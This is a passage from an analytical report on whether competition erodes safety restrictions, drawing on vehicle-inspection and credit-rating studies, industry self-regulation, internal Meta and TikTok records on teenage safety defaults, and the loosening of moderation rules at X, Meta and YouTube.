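A 61% fall in these prices is far larger than the drop from $8 to $7 per user that favoured strict rules in the worked example. But even if the figures are taken at face value, the fall would favour strict rules only while it lasted, and an owner with enough money could wait for advertisers to return.

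### Car inspections

None of these experiments changed the number of rivals, and there are too few large platforms to compare those that gained a rival with those that did not. Vehicle inspection stations make that comparison possible. Governments often license private garages to check car emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution harms everyone else. A garage that enforces the rule may therefore lose customers to one that does not.

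Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one, then compared pass rates after accounting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass.

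The effect is small, but several checks suggest that competition caused it. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and competition did not raise pass rates for their cars either. The effect was concentrated among cars built before 2001, for which the testing rules made it easier to erase a fault from the car's computer without repairing it. Extra competitors made almost no difference for newer cars. Rules may therefore be more likely to survive competition if they are hard to evade.

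Bennett and colleagues also found that new stations responded more to competition than established ones. Pass rates rose by about 0.29 percentage points per nearby competitor at new stations, against 0.07 at established ones. But where there were no competitors, new stations' pass rates were about one percentage point lower. On these estimates, a new station becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five competitors within 0.2 miles, and just 6% of stations had that many. The figures therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's argument that new stations lead the race to the bottom.

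*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each local market, and it added competitors in 13 markets, mainly because the number of cars had grown. When a competitor entered, cars at the existing stations became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the full inspection. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected only half as many polluting cars. Air pollution near these markets increased by about 20%.

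The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and each further competitor added less. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had plenty of competition. To check, they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, and found almost no effect, even though the test readings there showed clear signs of cheating. Similarly, researchers may find no difference between a market with five chatbots and one with six, because the pressure to loosen restrictions began when the second chatbot entered.

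Pass rates in Chile also began to rise at least two quarters before the new station opened. Companies knew about the opening a year ahead and seem to have started building a reputation for easy passes. Platforms may likewise loosen their rules before they lose any users, as in Dwork and colleagues' model.

The state fixes the price of a test, so inspection stations, like free social networks and chatbots, cannot attract customers by charging less and have more reason to compete on leniency. In other ways, stations are more vulnerable to this pressure than platforms. Nearly every driver wants a pass, whereas many users want moderation, and a driver can change stations without leaving friends behind. But a station that passes a dirty car breaks the law and can lose its licence, while a platform that drops a voluntary rule usually risks neither.

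A stricter written rule may not help if the people applying it have reasons to be lenient. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a change in emissions limits that put more cars at risk of failing. More than half of those cars passed as soon as the new limits took effect.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Their competitor Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others.

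*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to see how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one standard deviation, the older agencies' ratings rose by an average of 0.19 of a step, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, for instance from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and added more financial data, the estimate fell to about one in nine and became less certain.

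The ratings also became less informative. In one calculation, companies with a poor rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one where Fitch was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch was strong. Becker and Milbourn explain this by treating accuracy as an investment in reputation, which costs money and displeases clients now but brings in business later. An agency that expects rivals to take some of that business has less reason to invest.

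Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later disputed this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved features of each industry. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for permanent differences between industries, so the disagreement is presumably about other changes in those industries while Fitch was growing there. The credit-rating evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from Chile, where a government decision brought in the competitor.

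*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers credit ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, gained share. An established company may therefore respond to a lax newcomer by becoming stricter instead of copying it. Regulatory pressure also weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings.

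Who pays also seems to matter. Becker and Milbourn point to research on stock analysts in which competition had good effects. Investors who rely on the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and want it to be accurate, which fits the prediction that a restriction lasts longer when the paying customer wants it. Platforms are a mixed case, since a social network earns money from advertisers while its users decide how much time to spend there. Users may also notice a change in moderation within days, whereas a credit rating can take ten or twenty years to prove wrong.

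### Promises without penalties

Companies that fear being undercut can jointly promise to be careful. The American chemical industry did this in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all members to join a programme called Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The programme called for companies to reduce pollution but set no targets for how much. Members graded their own progress and did not need outside verification, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

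In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the promise changed behaviour. They used data from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, which records factories' emissions of dangerous chemicals, on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members.

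The stronger evidence that the programme failed is that members did not improve faster than non-members. Their higher pollution does not in itself show failure, because dirty companies may have joined in order to improve. King and Lenox explain the lack of faster improvement by suggesting that membership can work as a smoke screen. If outsiders cannot see which companies are making an effort, a company gains the programme's good name without paying for cleaner factories.

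The study did not compare different levels of competition, so it cannot show whether competition weakens a shared promise. It does show that such a promise can fail to change behaviour even while every signatory formally keeps it. The comparison with platforms is also imperfect because the chemical industry disclosed more. Factories had to report their emissions to the government before and after the programme began, which gave King and Lenox data to work with, while platforms publish much less about the harm their services cause.

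King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from activist groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The American nuclear power industry came closer to this model. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected members' plants and, according to King and Lenox, twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

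## Internal company documents on safety and rivals

Studies of inspection stations and rating agencies show what companies did as competition grew, but not what their managers were thinking. Internal records are better evidence of managers' thinking because their writers usually did not expect outsiders to read them. Since 2021, a leak, a badly redacted court filing and lawsuits over harm to minors have made public many such records from TikTok and from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

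### Why the records can mislead

*Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page court brief, is one of the richest collections of internal company documents. School districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google filed it to persuade a federal judge that their claims deserved a trial. Lawyers in that position quote the material that looks worst for the other side. Meta responded in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers had "selectively cited" its documents and taken snippets of conversation out of context.

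People who retell the records also choose what to include. A press release from a campaign group, The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), claims that Meta only began to introduce private defaults for minors in 2024, but the brief describes a partial version from 2021. An account on the website of Senator Schatz's office says Meta dropped the idea in 2019 "after finding" that it would "likely smash engagement". In the brief, the phrase about engagement is an early reaction from the growth team, which was responsible for increasing user numbers, and Meta's leaders did not clearly refuse until April 2020.

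The districts also stretch one of Meta's figures in their brief. Meta estimated that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. The districts multiply this by 365 and describe the resulting 1.9 billion as unwanted interactions "between adults and minors", which is narrower than their first description.

Even a formal memo may not reveal the real motive. According to the districts' brief, Meta leaders who had already rejected private defaults asked researchers in April 2020 for "a story that frames our decision". The researchers wrote an internal note defending the existing settings, mainly on the grounds that they helped new users form "positive connections" with strangers. It mentioned growth only in passing, so anyone who read only the note would conclude that growth had hardly mattered. In private, the same researchers thought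 Meta should "man up and default people".

Safety information can be removed from internal documents before it reaches decision-makers. MLex (2026) describes a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting information about teenagers' safety before it went to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. But a gap in one document does not necessarily mean that information was withheld. The Jerusalem Post reported that an Instagram design director testified in 2026 that someone had removed a figure on teenagers' exposure to harmful content from a slide, but said under questioning by Meta's lawyer that the figure appeared on another slide.

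### Private accounts for teenagers on Instagram

Only approved followers can see what a private Instagram account posts. Teenagers could always choose this setting, but few people look for safety tools. Just 0.08% of young users turned on an optional tool that limited comments and messages from strangers. Safety staff therefore wanted Instagram to make teenagers' accounts private unless they chose otherwise. The districts' brief gives this sequence:

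| Date | Proposal or decision | Growth team's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | A researcher recommends private accounts for all teenagers, and Meta puts the question off | "This will likely smash engagement" |
| March–April 2020 | Researchers study the default again, and leaders refuse it | Loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year |
| August 2020 | Five teams recommend launching the default, and leaders do not launch it | 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years |
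| 2021 | New users under 16 see a sign-up screen with "private" already selected | Not public |
| Late 2024 | Meta applies the default to all teenage accounts | Not public |

The August 2020 decision is the clearest evidence of motive. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams wanted to launch the plan, and only the growth team objected. Employees later wrote that the growth impact "was too high" and that Meta had "scrapped" it over growth concerns.

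None of the messages that the districts quote about this decision mentions TikTok or Snapchat. The growth team was worried about "friending losses". A teenager with a private account makes fewer connections and so has less reason to come back. One employee said that people who start with a private account "just use the platform a lot less". That would happen even if Instagram had no competitors, so a monopolist would share the team's concern, and the records do not document a link to a rival.

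Competition may still have made Meta more concerned about losing teenagers. The Washington Post's *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram* (2023) reports that young people were flocking to Snapchat and TikTok, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited competition with TikTok when he announced a new focus on young adults in October 2021. The Information's *Behind Instagram Head Adam Mosseri’s Mixed Record on Youth Safety* reports that Mosseri did not always follow through on teenage safety while under pressure to compete with TikTok. These accounts show at most that competitive pressure and weak follow-through on safety happened at the same time, because Zuckerberg was explaining a business strategy and The Information was giving its own interpretation.

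In January 2021, TikTok made accounts private by default for users aged 13 to 15, two months before Meta's leaders returned to the idea. TikTok was then stricter than Meta on this point, although competition from TikTok was supposedly the reason Meta could not be strict. Meta may have been copying TikTok, or both companies may have been responding to regulators. One Meta employee wrote that the company's 2021 change was "about looking good to regulators" so that they would not block a planned Instagram for children under 13. The same employee saw "no detectable benefit" in Meta's safety measurements, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. Neither message can be taken as the view of the whole company.

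The 2021 version did not change existing accounts, and it let new users switch to "public" on the same screen. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told The Washington Post that in internal tests, eight in ten young people accepted the private setting. The districts argue that a pre-selected option produces fewer private accounts than a true default and that Meta knew this.

Meta now cites making accounts private by default as proof that it puts safety first, because the change could reduce engagement and growth. That is true of the 2024 decision, but Meta took about five years after the first recommendation to adopt the full default, and its general defence of its record does not explain the refusals of 2020.

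### A ban on cosmetic surgery filters

Another Instagram decision from the same months was much more closely connected to competition. In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery while it consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority recommended prohibiting the filters because of their known effects on body image and mental health. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, so users could again make and share the filters, although Instagram would not promote them in its gallery.

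An internal document quoted in the districts' brief lists "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations. According to the document, any restriction is likely to reduce engagement "if people go elsewhere". A witness also testified that banning such popular filters "would have felt like a competitive loss". This evidence is the closest thing in the Instagram records to a documented link between competition and the loosening of a safety restriction, though the quoted passages name no particular rival and the districts do not quote the other considerations in full. In this case Meta also loosened a restriction that was already in force, whereas with private accounts it delayed a new one.

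The difference between the two decisions fits the economic models. Users wanted the filters and could find similar ones in other apps, so a ban gave them a reason to leave. A private default mainly reduced how many connections people made on Instagram itself.

### Facebook's ranking change

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked a large set of the company's internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used company records in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* to reconstruct how Facebook changed its ranking of posts in January 2018. The new system rewarded "meaningful social interactions". A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for five, and a significant comment for 30.

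Zuckerberg said publicly that the change would improve users' well-being and that they would probably spend less time on Facebook. Internal memos describe another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. After the change, users spent less time on the platform, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

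Angry posts did well under the new system because they attracted comments and reshares. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The change gave some harmful posts a wider audience, though it did not permit any new kind of post.

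Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. The company did this for civic and health information in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to the memo she wrote afterwards, would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. In August 2021, after criticism over the Capitol riot, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to signals such as the likelihood of resharing for political content.

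The 2018 change and the 2020 refusal both show concern about engagement, but neither was explained by pointing to a rival. Facebook's data scientists "never really figured out" why engagement had declined, so the records cannot show that competitors caused it. They do show that concern about engagement can also favour restrictions. In a training video about the 2018 change, an employee warned that people would probably leave the app "if it's bad for them". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 2023 Instagram presentation reported that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram.

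### TikTok's screen-time prompt

Fourteen state attorneys general investigated TikTok for two years. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024, and TikTok's records became public by accident when reporters were able to read the lawsuit's blacked-out passages (Allyn 2024, NPR). Some of the passages concerned a tool that prompted teenagers to stop using the app after 60 minutes a day.

TikTok tested the prompt, which appeared at 60 minutes of daily use, and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. According to the state's complaint, as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the company had three measures of success for the tool, and a reduction in screen time was not one of them. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok also planned to "revisit the design"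 if the prompt reduced use by more than 10%. A 10% reduction would still have left the average at about 98 minutes.

Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that a TikTok spokesman called it "highly irresponsible" of NPR to share material that a court had since sealed, and said the company had "robust safeguards". The published passages about the prompt do not name Instagram or any other rival. They show TikTok protecting the time users spend on its app, which it would want to do even without competitors. The prompt could stay in place for years without harming TikTok much, so its survival is weak evidence about whether effective restrictions last.

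Instagram's equivalent, "Take a Break", was optional when it launched, and only 0.45% of users adopted it. According to the districts, its designers could not test it as a default for new teenage users because leaders considered such features a "one-way door", since removing a safety default after launch would look "really bad". If other companies think the same way, the prospect of bad publicity may keep them from removing restrictions, but also from adopting restrictions they might later want to remove. Fortune (2026) reported from Mosseri's testimony that Instagram made the reminder a default for teenagers with its 2024 teen accounts.

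### Trials and settlements in 2026

A New Mexico jury found Meta liable in March 2026, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents plaintiffs in these cases. In May, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with Breathitt County in Kentucky, the first school district due to go to trial in the federal litigation. By June, 2,664 federal cases were pending.

On June 29 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' case against Meta in the company's favour without a trial, finding "numerous disputes of fact". At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, here the states, so her order did not establish that their account of the internal records was correct. The trial began in Oakland, California, in August.

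The trial ended on August 26, before the jury reached a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The sum is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, which gives the figure as $17.1 billion.

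Under a legal settlement, Meta also agreed to cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during school hours, check users' ages more reliably and limit features such as "like" counts. Meta had tested hiding like counts as a safety feature in early 2020 but shelved the idea rather than accept the loss of revenue. According to the districts' brief, hiding the counts reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29% in the test.

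### Whether the teenage defaults have lasted

Instagram's full private default has been in place for about two years. Meta extended teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger in 2025, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The protection still misses many teenagers because it depends on Meta knowing their ages. According to one internal document in the districts' brief, 30% to 40% or more of teenagers are registered as adults.

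Several laws and official guidelines now favor private default settings for minors. Britain's Children's Code, a statutory data protection code, has called for high-privacy default settings for children since September 2021. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act recommend private accounts by default. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires them for minors unless a parent agrees otherwise, although the technology trade group NetChoice has challenged the law in court.

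Meta introduced the full default when dozens of states were already suing it, and legal pressure has grown since. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube face many of the same rules and lawsuits, so Meta risks losing fewer teenagers to a laxer rival than if it acted alone. The default's survival is therefore weak evidence that a purely voluntary restriction can withstand competition.

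## Changes to moderation rules at X, Meta and YouTube

While Meta was tightening its rules for teenagers, it relaxed its rules on what adults may say about each other. X and YouTube also loosened their speech rules between 2022 and 2025. The table lists one major change at each company.

| Entry | X (then Twitter) | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 2020: rule against COVID-19 misinformation | December 2016: fact-checking by outside organisations | December 2020: ban on claims that fraud decided the US election |
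| Rival's gain | Parler grew in 2020, then collapsed in January 2021 | Telegram was growing | Rumble grew in 2022, then shrank in early 2023 |
| Change | November 2022: enforcement stops | January 2025: fact-checking ends in the US | June 2023: ban ends |
| Reason given | Free speech | Too many mistakes, and a "cultural tipping point" | Open political debate |
| Other explanations | New owner, cost-cutting | New government, excessive errors, cost-cutting | Pressure from Congress |
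| Outcome | Loosened | Replaced in the US by notes that users write, kept elsewhere | Loosened |

### X after the sale

Elon Musk promised fewer restrictions on speech before he bought Twitter on October 27, 2022. Most of its workers, including many who handled safety, soon resigned or lost their jobs, as Hickey, Fessler and colleagues recount in *X under Musk's leadership* (2025). The company also disbanded its outside advisory council on safety, and in November it stopped enforcing its rule against COVID-19 misinformation. It adopted the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people.

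Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech in English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for slurs and similar terms, then used a program to discard posts unlikely to be hateful. They read 100 of the remaining posts and found that 91 were clearly harmful. The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after the sale, while ordinary posts increased by only 8%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. The paper gives two figures for the rise in likes on ordinary posts, 4% and 24%, both much smaller. Likes are only a rough guide to how many people saw a post, but these results are hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that views of hate speech were falling.

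The increase began just before the sale, so the staff cuts cannot have started it. Users may have expected the new owner to be more tolerant. The cuts may then have kept the level high, but Hickey and colleagues had no access to internal decisions and do not claim that the cuts had this effect.

Competition for users does not explain X's changes well. Musk announced his intentions before he owned the company, and he cut staff throughout the business. He said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, which gave him a reason to reverse course, but X kept its looser rules. Advertisers may since have become more cautious about leaving. In comments to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ICLE, a law and economics research centre, noted that an FTC inquiry into platform "censorship" also seemed to cover whether the companies that stopped advertising on X had organised an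 illegal boycott.

### Meta's announcement in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States and drop many restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. Meta's automated filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, would now focus on illegal and severe ones, and Meta would act on the rest only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff", but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts.

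Meta's written rules now allow users to allege "mental illness or abnormality" on the basis of gender or sexual orientation (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). They still ban other slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial, according to Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules*.

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, may have been mistakes. That is a good reason to make filters more cautious, but it does not explain why Meta began allowing users to call gay people mentally ill, because a filter that removed such a post in 2024 was applying the old rule correctly.

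Zuckerberg also gave political reasons, calling the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" and saying that Meta would work with President Trump against foreign governments "pushing to censor more". *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs* (O'Grady and Scott Morton, 2025) notes that Zuckerberg had visited Trump in November, Meta had given $1 million to the inauguration fund, and Trump's friend Dana White was joining Meta's board. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the change to fear of Trump's retribution and frustration with high error rates.

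Zuckerberg said that Meta would replace fact-checks with notes written by users, "similar to X". These notes appear on a post only when contributors who usually disagree find them helpful. He cited X, a competitor, as the model for the new system but did not say that Meta was losing users to it, so his remark does not establish a link between competition and the change.

Meta also kept fact-checking outside the United States. In March 2026 the EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, was still discussing the end of that fact-checking as a possibility (EFCSN, 2026). Meta had asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, what to consider when deciding whether to exclude a country from the expansion of Community Notes, which are written by users. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the board warned of risks in repressive countries, around some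 elections and during conflicts. As of June 2026 Meta was still considering how to expand the notes (Meta, *Community Notes PAO*, 2026).

Meta ended fact-checking in the United States first, but it also competes with X, TikTok and Telegram in Europe, so competition would have been a reason to end it there as well. The change of government in Washington better explains why Meta started with the United States, although Meta may also have wanted to test Community Notes in its home market.

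### Meta's figures since the change

Meta estimates the *prevalence* of each kind of violation, which is the share of content views that go to posts breaking the rule. The table shows its figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook beside its estimates of wrongful removals.

| Quarter | Violent content's share of views | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 10–20% of removals |
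| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | Number halved in the US |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Under 10% of Facebook removals worldwide |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Similar, except during a brief software fault |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | About 9% of Facebook removals worldwide |

By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had cut the number of moderation mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Part of that drop may reflect weaker enforcement, since a company that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake. The share of removals that are wrong is a better measure, and it also seems to have fallen.

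Meta describes prevalence as largely stable for most kinds of violation, but the reported prevalence of violent content on Facebook tripled in 18 months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes part of the first increase to the effort to reduce mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the larger increase later that year mainly to new training that changed how reviewers labelled posts, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest increase to real-world events. Because the measurement method changed, the figures cannot show how much of the tripling was due to looser enforcement.

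Prevalence has a more serious weakness as a measure of the effect of loosening a rule, because Meta counts only violations of the current rule. A post calling gay people mentally ill could count as hateful in December 2024 but not in February 2025. The reported prevalence of hateful conduct could therefore stay the same even if users saw more posts that Meta used to ban.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive Facebook comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after Meta changed its moderation rules. Threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and expressions of hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. A Meta spokesman replied in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025".

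Both statements can be true, because Meta's figure covers its whole platform, while CCDH looked at a small, heavily targeted group. CCDH's totals also depend on how many comments lawmakers received, and political events may have raised that number. But the new wording on hate cannot explain the increase in threats, which Meta banned before and after the change. Weaker enforcement or angrier politics could explain it.

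### YouTube's exemptions and reinstatements

YouTube loosened its rules in several steps and announced only some of them. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, YouTube stopped removing claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election in June 2023, reversing a December 2020 policy. YouTube retired some COVID-19 rules in 2023 and the remaining standalone ones in 2024, though false medical claims can still break its general rule on medical misinformation.

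On December 18, 2024, YouTube told moderators to apply a wider exemption for videos in the public interest. It raised the limit on rule-breaking content in such videos from a quarter of the video to half. Moderators were to leave a video up when its value for free expression might outweigh the risk of harm, and to consult a superior if in doubt. In one training example, YouTube kept a 43-minute political discussion that contained a slur against a transgender person. The New York Times found the change in training material, according to *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (The Star, 2025).

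A YouTube spokesperson said the company regularly updates its exceptions to reflect what people are discussing. In the first quarter of 2025, YouTube removed 22% more videos for hate and abuse than a year earlier. Removals also depend on how many such videos people upload, so the increase does not show that the exemption had little effect.

In September 2025 Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee in a letter that creators banned under YouTube's abandoned COVID-19 and election rules would have a chance to return. The committee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, had subpoenaed the company. Six days later, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Wall Street Journal reported that YouTube would pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. In October YouTube began to let some banned creators apply for a new channel, but without their old subscribers.

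Alphabet's letter said that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove videos that broke no rules. Raskin (2025), a Democratic congressman on the committee, objected that YouTube's staff had contradicted this. One vice president of product management did not recall officials pressuring them or their team, and a second testified similarly. However, product managers might not know what officials had said to colleagues who dealt with government.

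Of the three companies, Alphabet came closest to giving a competitive motive. In the letter, it praised conservative creators for their "extensive reach" and "must-watch" interviews, as quoted in CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. Rumble, a video site with lighter moderation, had recruited many such creators, including Dan Bongino, whom YouTube had banned. But the quoted passages do not mention Rumble, and Alphabet was writing to a committee whose Republican leaders wanted to hear that it valued conservatives.

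### How large the laxer rivals were

The companies' own figures give a rough idea of scale, although some count accounts and others count monthly or daily users.

| Service | Users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | About 15 million accounts | January 2021 |
| Rumble | 68 million a month | Late 2024 |
| Telegram | 950 million a month | July 2024 |
| Twitter | 238 million a day | Mid-2022 |
| YouTube | Over 2 billion a month | Since 2019 |
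| Meta's apps together | 3.35 billion a day | December 2024 |

Gab and Truth Social are also small. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that Parler, Gab, Rumble, Truth Social and Telegram were each a regular source of news for about 2% of American adults or fewer.

The timing is also evidence against the competition explanation. Parler had already lost most of its importance when Musk bought Twitter. Rumble had 80 million monthly users at the end of 2022 but 44 million by mid-2023, when YouTube dropped its rule on election claims. YouTube's managers would have had more reason to react to Rumble's growth six months earlier.

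Telegram is the exception on size, but most people use it for messaging, often alongside other social media. It also became somewhat stricter after French police arrested its founder in August 2024.

Managers at a large company may still worry about a small rival if it attracts especially valuable users or if they expect many more users to follow. No documented evidence has emerged that such worries led to the changes at X, Meta or YouTube.

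### Political timing

YouTube widened its exemption six weeks after the November 2024 election, and Meta announced its changes three weeks after that. The companies have different products, so the close timing suggests a common cause, and the election is the obvious candidate. The election cannot explain YouTube's decision of June 2023, when Joe Biden was president, but by then Republicans had won control of the House of Representatives and were investigating how platforms moderated speech.

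Users' tastes may also have changed. ICLE argues that platforms set their rules mainly to balance the interests of users and advertisers, not to suppress opinions. Zuckerberg said that Meta was hearing from users who wanted political posts again after earlier asking for fewer. That plausibly explains why Meta decided to recommend more political content. There is less evidence that users wanted more insults about sexual orientation, and tastes are unlikely to change as suddenly as the rules did.

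Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, called the changes "a rapid race to the bottom" and said companies save money on moderation while keeping more content online to attract users. Saving money was plausibly part of the motive, but the companies could have done that in any year, so it does not explain why Meta and YouTube acted that winter.

### The argument that monopoly weakens safety

O'Grady and Scott Morton argue that Meta could reduce safety because it had too little competition, and they reject the idea that competition pushes safety down. If Coca-Cola stopped testing its drinks, they write, customers would switch to Pepsi, but people who dislike Meta's moderation have nowhere comparable to go. Zuckerberg's remark that users who left would be "virtue signaling" fits this account, since he does not seem to have feared losing many users.

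Their argument also depends on costs. Software costs about the same to develop whether it serves a million people or a billion, but the cost of human reviewers grows with the number of users. A very large platform therefore prefers automated safety measures and has the most to gain from cutting human review. Users do not punish it much for such cuts, partly because they cannot easily judge how a service affects their mental health or what better moderation would look like.

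In November 2025 a federal court rejected the FTC's case against Meta, ruling that the company was not a monopolist. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps. After India banned TikTok in 2020, people there spent more time on Facebook and Instagram. The court also rejected the claim that Meta had let its products deteriorate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). Euronews (2026) reported that the FTC has appealed.

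The ruling weakens the claim that Meta's users had no alternatives, but it does not settle whether competition protects safety. The evidence on quality covered things like the number of ads and the mix of videos and friends' posts, not moderation. TikTok and YouTube can draw users' time away from Meta without offering better protection against abuse.

O'Grady and Scott Morton also compare platforms to carmakers that did not fit seat belts until regulators required them. Carmakers had competitors, so the comparison suggests that competition does not produce safety when customers cannot judge it or will not pay for it. If so, regulation would be necessary whether or not Meta is a monopolist.

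Meta launched Threads, a text-based network that resembles X, in July 2023, and Bluesky, a similar network, opened to everyone in February 2024. By December 2024 Threads had more than 300 million monthly users, and Bluesky had about 25 million accounts, rising to 40 million by late 2025. People who wanted stricter moderation than X offered could therefore leave, and some did, but X did not restore its old rules. X is unusual, however, because Musk had political aims and could afford to lose money on it.

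The growth of Meta's Threads gave the company a reason to keep its moderation rules. Threads had attracted 300 million people under stricter moderation than X's, but Meta relaxed that moderation a month later. People who had moved to Threads to escape X and disliked the new rules had only much smaller networks to turn to. This supports a narrower version of O'Grady and Scott Morton's argument, in which Meta faced strong competition for people's time but little risk of losing users because of moderation.

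### Rules that survived

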